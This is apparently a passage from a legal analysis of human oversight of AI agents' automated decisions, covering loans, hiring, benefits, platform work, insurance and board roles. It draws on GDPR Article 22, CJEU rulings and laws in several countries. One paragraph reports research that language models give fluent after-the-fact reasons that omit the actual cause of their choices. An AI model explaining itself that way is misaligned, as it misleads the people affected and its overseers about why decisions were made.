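In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, although he made every click, so people who applied for the same job may have different rights. Agent A's recruiter, who rejects fifty people with one click based on one-line reasons, has an even weaker claim to meaningful involvement. The issue also matters to EU employers because, as Min reports in *The ADM moment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

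Before AI agents were common, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He also warned that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame the reviewer when it fails.

### Approving 600 actions in a day

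Suppose a bank employee approves 600 of an agent's loan refusals in an eight-hour day. Each comes with payslips and bank statements, and she has the training and authority to change the decision. If she takes no breaks, she has 48 seconds for each refusal. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read some 190 words in that time, or less than half a page.

A reviewer who spends 48 seconds on a loan file and reads only the agent's summary very probably fails the GDPR test, because nobody can consider the relevant data in that time. She fails the ICO's version for the same reason, and the profiling behind a credit decision weakens the bank's case further. California's rules give the bank a little more room to argue, since they do not mention "all" relevant data, but she has still not analysed the information outside the summary. If the California rules cover these refusals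 at all, the refusals are probably automated.

Her speed does not affect whether the rules apply in Colorado and Australia, because the agent's output shaped the refusals either way. In Colorado it matters only if an applicant later asks for "meaningful human review". The statute requires that reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output, which would take longer than 48 seconds. She clearly passes only one test in the table, the one for the UK's intelligence services, and she would pass it even if she had approved nothing and only had the chance to object.

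She may have approved all 600 because the agent was right each time, so the time she spent on each is better evidence of whether she rubber-stamped them than her approval rate. For a simple action, such as refunding a duplicate payment of €12, 48 seconds may be plenty.

The bank could also divide her time differently. If 570 of the actions are requests for missing documents and 30 are refusals, she can spend 20 seconds on each request, just over three hours in total, and 9 minutes and 40 seconds on each refusal. This might well count as meaningful involvement if the bank has sorted the actions correctly and the agent hasn't ended anyone's application through a document request that nobody followed up.

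### Does required review constrain an agent?

One argument is that organizations will put a person between the agent and the people it affects to avoid the duties attached to automated decisions. That person would see the facts that matter, recognize a wrong decision and stop it, so the agent could not impose a seriously wrong decision on anyone.

Organizations have a stronger incentive to involve a human in the EU, where decisions made without human involvement are banned with exceptions, than in the UK. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful in the UK with safeguards, and the ICO leaves employers free to choose either route. In Colorado and Australia, adding a reviewer does not take a decision outside the rules unless the software's part becomes minor.

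It is more doubtful whether the reviewer sees the facts that matter. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the agent is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act, and that an agent's behaviour can be hard to observe or explain. The experiments are evidence against assuming that reviewers recognize errors, at least when the error is a bias spread across many cases. The Joint Research Centre's study of professionals suggests that some reviewers who notice a problem will still put the company first.

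The remaining constraint is on volume. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can review 48 files in an eight-hour day, and 600 files a day need thirteen people. An agent could process all 600 much faster. This constraint is substantial only where regulators insist on a proper review of every file. Otherwise the bank can have one person review all 600 in a day, at 48 seconds each.

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from bad design, and that a bank could thoroughly check a random sample instead. Suppose the same employee spends 16 minutes on each of 30 decisions drawn at random from the day's 600, and the agent has made the same mistake in 12 of the 600. Her sample has about a 46 percent chance of including at least one of those 12 on the first day, and over 95 percent after five such days. If 16 minutes are enough to recognize the mistake, she will probably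 find it within a week. If she reviewed all 600 files at 48 seconds each, she would see all 12 affected files every day but might not notice the mistake in any of them.

Sampling is therefore probably the better way to find a recurring fault, and the bank should do it. But the ICO says that sampling does not amount to meaningful involvement, since 570 applicants a day have had no human reviewer. The decisions remain solely automated, and the bank must comply with the rules for them.

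Friction means making approval slower or harder. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that, for instance, made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Their 199 participants relied on wrong advice less with these designs than with an explanation alone, though they liked the designs less. Wilson and colleagues also found that taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13 percent more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. These gains are useful but leave much of the bias in place. Friction also takes up time the bank hoped to save, so managers will be tempted to remove it.

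A reviewer with the power to stop the agent needs to notice patterns, such as a sudden rise in refusals from one postcode, rather than judge each file. The AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems provide for this power. Stopping the agent limits how long a fault can last but does not help the people it has already refused.

Good monitoring also carries legal risk. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organizations to track how often reviewers change decisions that people have challenged, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A regulator can later use the same figures as evidence that the organization knew about the fault. Reed and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to prefer not to know, and a duty to keep such records would partly remove that incentive.

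Min defends human involvement on different grounds. He argues that if AI becomes more accurate than people, oversight will be harder to justify as a way of catching errors, but privacy law's requirement will survive because it rests on self-determination. This explains why a person might object to a machine's decision even when it is correct. However, it doesn't support the kind of review that most organizations provide. An employee who silently approves a refusal gives the applicant no more say than the software did, and the applicant usually doesn't know that the employee exists. If self-determination is the aim, the person affected needs a chance to speak before the decision takes effect, which Uber's drivers did not get.

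## GDPR Article 22: a ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits an EU lender from letting an AI agent refuse loans without real human involvement, unless one of three exceptions applies. It also sets out safeguards and a stricter rule for sensitive data. The European Commission wants to rewrite the article, and the UK has already replaced its own version.

### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

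Under paragraph 2, the ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Which exception an organization can use depends largely on its relationship with the people affected. The benefits office that runs Agent B has no contract with its claimants, and people who depend on the money cannot freely refuse consent, so the office needs a law that allows automated suspensions. Agent A's employer has a similar problem with consent, since few applicants would risk a job by saying no. It could argue instead that automated sifting is necessary for hiring. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities thought this could be true of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but an employer with 400 can have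 staff read them.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the legal exception, the authorising law must supply the safeguards. The controller can provide all three rights after the decision, so an agent may refuse a loan before the lender hears from the applicant.

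Paragraph 4 forbids solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. The only exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest, so the contract exception alone is never enough. Both exceptions require suitable protection for the person.

Article 22(4)'s limit on using sensitive data affects agents more than scoring programs. A lender's scoring program that takes in income, debts and payment history does not process union fees, but an agent reading three months of bank statements may find a union fee, a donation to a mosque and a bill from a fertility clinic. In 2022 the CJEU held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive facts indirectly. The lender can argue that the agent did not base a refusal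 on the clinic's bill, but this is hard to prove for a language model, so it is safer to remove such lines before the agent reads the statements.

### A ban or a right to object

Paragraph 1 is worded as a "right", so it might apply only when somebody invokes it. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021. The article's position, straight after the right to object in Article 21, also supports it. If it were correct, a lender could automate every refusal and deal only with the few applicants who objected.

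The data protection authorities had taken the opposite view in 2018. They pointed to the GDPR's preamble, which describes when automated decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The consent exception also supports their view, because organizations would have little reason to ask for consent if a person's silence were enough.

The CJEU settled the question in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" that applies without anyone having to invoke it individually. A regulator can therefore act without a complaint, and the lender must be able to show which exception it relies on before its agent refuses anyone.

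### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR mentions explanations only in its preamble, not in Article 22(3). In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the regulation gave people no right to have an individual decision explained. The CJEU has since found such a right in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

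In that case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone company had turned the customer away because of Dun & Bradstreet Austria's credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet withheld details of it, claiming they were trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the firm had explained too little, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, thought it had explained enough. The customer went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the CJEU what counts as a sufficient explanation.

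The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the controller must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

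A controller that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. National law may not impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. This matters for a lender that bought its agent and has never seen the supplier's instructions to the model.

An agent asked why it refused will give a fluent answer, but it writes that answer after the fact, and the answer may have little to do with the cause. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choices with reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but in 2026 Reed and colleagues still described agents' explanations as unreliable. An invented reason fails the CJEU's test, which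 requires an explanation of the principles the controller actually applied.

The agent's log is better evidence, because it records which documents the agent opened and what each tool returned. The full log is too long to send, but an employee can use it to write a short explanation, for example that the agent closed the file because the company register did not list the applicant's employer. If the agent weighed several facts at once, the log will not show which mattered.

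The lender can then test the agent. Suppose it reruns the application 100 times with the applicant's real income of €2,100 a month, and the agent refuses 96 times. With an income of €2,400, it refuses 5 times. The lender can tell her that another €300 a month would very probably have changed the result, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested. To run this test, the lender must have kept the model version, instructions and tool outputs from the original decision, but suppliers regularly retire old models.

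A simpler design has the agent collect and check the documents and leaves the decision to a fixed scoring formula. The lender can then explain the formula's result as it would any other score, and use the log to explain where the inputs came from. A lender can therefore meet the CJEU's standard with an agent built on a language model, but this depends mainly on the records and design choices it makes before it refuses its first applicant.

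### Can an online lender rely on the contract exception?

Suppose the lender offers loans of €300 to €5,000 on its website and promises an answer within five minutes, day and night. Its agent refuses 600 applications a day with nobody checking them.

The refusals clearly concern a contract with the applicant, so the dispute is about the word "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the CJEU was similarly strict about the GDPR's general rule on processing data for contracts. It held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose, with no workable, less intrusive alternative.

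The lender can fairly argue that speed is part of what it sells when a customer needs a €300 loan at a shop's checkout, because an answer the next morning would come too late. The argument is much weaker for a €5,000 loan to repair a roof. The lender could also let the agent approve good applications at once and pass only the proposed refusals to staff. Reviewing them properly would take about thirteen employees, but that expense alone probably doesn't make automation indispensable.

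Even if automating the decision is necessary, using an agent may not be. A scoring program that uses ten facts about the applicant is less intrusive than an agent that reads her bank statements and looks up her employer. The lender would have to show that the agent makes better decisions, for instance by wrongly refusing fewer people.

The contract exception is therefore a risky basis for most of this lender's refusals. Explicit consent is safer if the lender gives applicants a real choice, such as an answer from the agent in five minutes or from a person by the next day. Applicants who choose the agent keep the rights in paragraph 3, and the lender must still exclude sensitive data from the decision.

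Consumer lenders face a further rule under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. These rights also cover partly automated checks, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

### The fight over reform

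The proposed reform of Article 22 also centres on the meaning of "necessary". In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI is already in force, but the part on data, which would amend Article 22, is not.

The Commission's proposal would no longer word Article 22 as a right. A significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. That is still a ban with exceptions, though it reads more like a permission. A new clause in the contract exception would change more, because the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The online lender would no longer have to explain why thirteen employees could not do the work.

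National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted changing Article 22's structure. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of those changes from the Council's first compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) from April says that the next compromise keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the Council's presidency also put the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. In the May compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital says that a controller is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. It adds that a controller with several equally effective automated options should choose the least intrusive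 one.

Recitals do not bind like articles, and under settled CJEU case law they cannot override an article's wording. But judges use them to interpret unclear words such as "necessary", so the lender would get much of what the Commission offered, with less certainty. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, keeps the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions "unless such processing" is necessary for a contract. Because the current article requires the decision to be necessary, a court could take the new phrase to mean that the automation itself must be, although the recital supports the opposite reading.

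The member states' ambassadors agreed on a mandate on 21 October, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rijo reports late changes on trade secrets and small companies. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) also covers personal data, cookies and AI training. Neither reports a new approach to Article 22, so the final wording is probably close to June's. It may still differ, because another June position changed. The presidency had refused to give AI training its own article, but the October mandate contains one (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

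None of this becomes law until the European Parliament agrees its position and the two sides negotiate a common text. Cornelißen expects Parliament's position in February 2027, which would miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by the EU's heads of government. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb, in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, counts 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. noyb campaigns on this issue and its figures cover the whole package, but they suggest the Commission's version of Article 22 could find support in Parliament.

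Supporters of the Commission's text can argue that the strict reading leaves the contract exception almost empty. A person can nearly always assess a loan by hand, and legislators presumably did not write an exception that nobody can use. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, and staff could spend their time on people who ask for it instead of clicking through 600 files. Experiments on human review support this, since reviewers often follow the machine anyway. Supporters also have reason to want the change in the article itself. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, repeats the blog's earlier warning that data protection authorities would read any new exemptions narrowly. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv calls the Council's retreat a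 step in entirely the wrong direction.

Opponents can answer that the new clause would leave little of the ban for private companies. Every loan, job, tenancy and insurance policy requires a decision about whether to enter into a contract. If it no longer matters whether a person could make that decision, the exception would cover nearly all of them. People would then depend on rights they must know about and have time to use. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), the presidency argued more cautiously that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles, and that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine.

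The opponents are probably right about the clause's effect, and their argument also applies, less strongly, to the Council's recital. If the aim is to allow quick small loans, legislators could specifically permit them under the existing exception for decisions authorised by law, without changing the general test.

A less noticed change proposed by the Commission would let controllers refuse people's requests for access to personal data if the requests serve purposes "other than the protection of their data". People must make such requests to get the explanation at issue in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A rejected loan applicant who wants the lender's reasons in order to sue might have the request refused. The Council's June draft instead requires the controller to show that the person making the request has an abusive intention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki,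 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers. It also notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights.

### The UK's opposite choice

UK law contained the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A UK lender's agent may now refuse loans without one of the three exceptions if the lender has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as legitimate interests, and provides the safeguards in Article 22C, such as notice and human intervention on request.

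The ban still applies under Article 22B to significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special categories of data. The lender may automate these only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A second, narrower ban covers organizations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime.

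The word "partly" is now the main constraint on an agent. If a single union fee on a bank statement influences a refusal, the whole decision falls under the ban again, so a UK lender has as much reason as an EU lender to filter the statements.

The European Commission renewed its approval of UK data protection law in December 2025, which allows personal data to keep flowing from the EU. The Commission therefore did not regard a general ban as essential, although it judged the UK system as a whole. The UK rules have been in force for only ten months, which is too short to show whether refused applicants use their new safeguards.

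### Korea and Brazil

South Korea added Article 37-2 to its Personal Information Protection Act, effective March 2024. It lets people refuse a decision by a fully automated system, expressly including AI, if the decision significantly affects their rights or duties. They may also ask for an explanation. The organization must then refrain from applying the decision or take a step such as having a person reconsider it, unless it has a justified reason not to.

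Korea thus adopted the reading that the CJEU rejected, because the protection applies only once the person acts. People also cannot refuse a decision based on consent, a statute or a contract, so an online borrower mainly has the right to an explanation. The article does not cover automated administrative decisions made under Korea's general law on public administration, so it might give no rights to a claimant whose benefit Agent B suspended.

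Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. The 2018 version required a natural person to do the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A Brazilian lender can therefore use one AI agent to review a loan refusal made by another.

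The lender must explain its criteria and procedures on request, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. This gives the applicant less than the CJEU's solution, because the audit does not have to produce an explanation for her.

### How regulators have enforced Article 22

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. The €825 million fine on Uber is far larger than the other known penalties. Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders could not obtain human intervention or contest decisions by its software. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024.

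Two German cases are closer to that of the online lender. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high income. The bank would not explain the rejection and gave him only general information about scoring. In 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 because it did not properly answer customers who asked why its software had turned them down.

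Both German fines were for failing to explain automated refusals, not for the refusals themselves. A regulator can establish from a few letters that a bank gave no reasons, whereas a case about necessity requires evidence on staffing, costs and alternatives. The contract exception therefore remains largely untested, and the more immediate risk for a lender using an agent is an unexplained refusal.

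All these cases concerned software that scored customers or managed workers, and regulators learned of the two German ones from customer complaints. If an agent closes an applicant's file without notice, the applicant gets no refusal letter to complain about. The EU's data protection authorities plan joint enforcement on automated recruitment in 2027, which does not depend on complaints and so may reach such cases first.

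## Decisions that may not be left to a machine

Some laws reserve a decision for a person, however accurate the software is. Suppose an agent that closes delivery couriers' accounts for fraud is right in 99 cases out of 100, and the employee it replaced was right in 90. Under the EU's rules on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, only the employee may close accounts. A court applying such a rule has to establish only who took the decision or, under some laws, whether a statute allowed a machine to take it, so it doesn't compare the error rates.

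In this example the rule leads to nine more wrong closures in every hundred. Its defenders can reply that the 99 percent figure usually comes from the company that wants to use the agent, and that outsiders can rarely check it beforehand. A person can also make an exception when a case calls for it, and has to answer for the result. China's agent guidelines reserve decisions for the agent's user, which here is the company.

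### Permission by statute in Germany and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated official decisions since January 2017, on two conditions. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between lawful outcomes, such as fining a shopkeeper or only warning her. It has a margin of assessment when the law uses an open term, such as "suitability" for a post, and the courts leave the final judgment to the authority.

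Broadcasting fees meet both conditions. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* gives the necessary permission by letting regional broadcasters issue fee notices without an official. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, added a duty to its version of section 35a to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. An agent is better suited to this duty than older software because it can read a letter from a resident explaining that she moved out in March.

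Section 35a does not cover Agent B, because German benefits offices follow the Social Code. Section 31a of its tenth book permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Agent B could probably process a routine annual increase under that rule. A serious mismatch between declared and recorded income is a good reason to involve an official, so the agent probably could not suspend a payment because of one.

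In France, an authority may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The constitutional court (Conseil constitutionnel) set this limit in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), after a group of senators challenged a law that widened the administration's power to make fully automated decisions about individuals. The court upheld the law, relying on its safeguards. An authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, must not use sensitive data, and must not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides an appeal. It must also control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm treated the person.

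An amendment in the Assemblée nationale had proposed the duty to explain. Its stated purpose was to stop officials from making automated decisions with algorithms they no longer mastered, and it named deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, as an example.

The ban on self-revising algorithms is hard to apply to AI agents. A language model usually stays the same from case to case until its supplier replaces it. An agent that keeps notes on past cases and consults them later comes closer to revising its own rules. But even an agent without such notes would probably not meet the duty to explain, because the explanations it gives for its decisions are unreliable.

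### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. It began in 2015 and compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with annual figures from the tax office, spread evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, and correctly claimed benefits for the thirteen fortnights without work. The program averaged her earnings over the year and credited her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. Entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the scheme in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing.

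Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. According to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, the government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

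Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked legal authority for its calculation, although it is a standard example of automation without legal authority. The Social Security (Administration) Act already let the agency use computer programs to make decisions, and an official who averaged income by hand, with no other evidence, would also have broken the law. The software made the error far more damaging because the agency had largely dropped the step in which staff asked employers for payslips.

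A German-style permission would not have fixed this fault by itself, although a legislature deciding whether to approve automated debts might have asked how the program calculated them. The fault could also recur less visibly. Agent B checks payroll records, and if an employer supplies only annual totals, an agent that chooses its own steps might divide them by 26 without being told to.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and called for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle, but on these two it promised only to consider a framework and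 an auditor, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. By early 2025 the framework had reached public consultation.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the commission protect individual rights better. He thinks they might also help with systemic harm, though this is untested, but do little about the deeper structural causes.

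### Closing a worker's account

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the clearest human-only rule in EU law. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The rule also protects self-employed couriers and drivers. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive does not let a platform argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

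Software may still recommend a closure. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection should help reviewers who would otherwise put the company first. Fines can reach the GDPR's maximum.

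Automated account closures are often wrong, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). They cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The phrase "equivalent detriment" will matter for agents that assign work. If an agent starts giving a courier's orders to others and hers fall from 40 a week to 2, she loses almost all her income from the account even though it stays open. A court could reasonably treat this as equivalent to a suspension, but the directive does not say how large the drop has to be.

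All but four member states missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. It adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and that about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

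A directive binds governments, so workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until it becomes part of national law. Until then, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. If an AI agent closes a Berlin courier's account today, the courier therefore relies mainly on Article 22, which the Dutch regulator used against Uber this August.

Many German couriers work for subcontractors, which creates another difficulty. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted workers, but if the platform's agent blocks a courier and the subcontractor then dismisses him, each company can claim that the other made the decision. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting in food delivery, an idea that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has also raised.

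### Refusing medical treatment

Health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and several US states reserve refusals for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI tools deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make these decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally. Texas went further in September 2025 and banned automated systems from making these denials "wholly or partly", which arguably covers a recommendation that a doctor follows.

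These laws let an insurer's AI agent approve treatment, such as a knee operation, but only a clinician may refuse it. They therefore require a clinician only for the decisions that can hurt patients.

California's list of what the clinician must consider matters because a clinician's signature alone is little evidence that they reviewed the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to consider a medical history. Cigna disputed the report.

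State insurance laws also largely do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law shields those plans from state regulation. Such plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government scores each system to decide how much must be reserved for humans. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk (up to 169 points) and 41 about mitigation (up to 77 points). Data questions carry the most risk points (55), followed by questions about the impact on people (52). The type of decision carries only 8.

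The department deducts 15 percent from its risk score if it has at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. It then divides the score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the level.

If a federal office gives Agent B 96 risk points, or 57 percent of the maximum, the agent is at level III, where a person must take the final decision. If the office also gives it 62 mitigation points, just over 80 percent of the maximum, its risk score falls by 15 percent to 81.6, or 48 percent. That puts the agent at level II, where it may suspend payments on its own. Good safeguards therefore remove the requirement for a human decision for systems in the lower part of level III, up to about 59 percent.

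The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that does not know how its agent treats unusual cases can therefore score lower on a risk question than one that knows its agent treats them badly.

The table gives the main requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

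| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effect | Brief, reversible | Short-term, likely reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details | Notice and published details |
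| Explanation | General, published | To the client with any refusal | To the client with any refusal | To the client with any refusal |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Who may take the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It also required people to review the system's output for accuracy and be able to override it.

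The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays the national child benefit, is exempt. So are programs that only perform calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. In German law, section 35a allows full automation only for such mechanical decisions.

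The evidence on compliance is thin and not very encouraging. In April 2024 The Canadian Press reported on a university register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than twenty impact assessments. Many of those tools made no decisions about clients or predated the directive, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules. The government also evidently had no complete list of its own. It assembled its first AI register, released in November 2025, from sources that included access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

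The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges. Enforcement is internal, and the Treasury Board decides the consequences for a department that ignores the rules. No outside regulator checks the score, but a claimant can still ask a court to review the decision itself.

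### Company directors

Some laws require a human to fill a role rather than make a particular decision. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. The board may still delegate daily business to managers, who can delegate it to AI agents, so Agent C could sign contracts for a Delaware company without any director seeing them.

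Directors may also take an AI agent's advice. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from another "person" with expert competence. An AI agent is none of these, so a director who relies on its report is safer if a human expert has checked and presented it.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The country's general law on joint-stock companies appears to limit board seats to natural persons, so SKAI's vote may legally be only advice that the other directors have agreed to count. If the vote were legally valid and decided a ruinous purchase, the fund could not recover any money from SKAI. Delaware's rule avoids this problem because someone who owes duties to the company is answerable for each vote.

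### An agent that leaves one click

Suppose an agent investigates a case, drafts the decision and writes the reasons, and an official only has to click "approve". Whether this satisfies a rule that reserves the decision for a human depends mostly on what the rule requires of the official.

Section 35a is the easiest to avoid. It covers only decisions made entirely by automatic means, so an office can argue that a decision an official approves with a click falls outside the section and needs no statutory permission. A court might find that a click without any examination is not a human decision, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber, but the section does not specify how much an official must do. The French ban on self-revising algorithms has a similar weakness, because it applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. According to a report on the French government portal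 Vie publique, courts and researchers have questioned how substantial human intervention is in decisions that authorities call "partially automated".

The Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take the decision but does not define what that involves, so courts could also disregard a mere click of approval under that law. California's insurance law is clearer because it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which a clinician who only clicks has not done. The Texas ban could apply even to a doctor who reads everything, if the agent's output formed part of the refusal.

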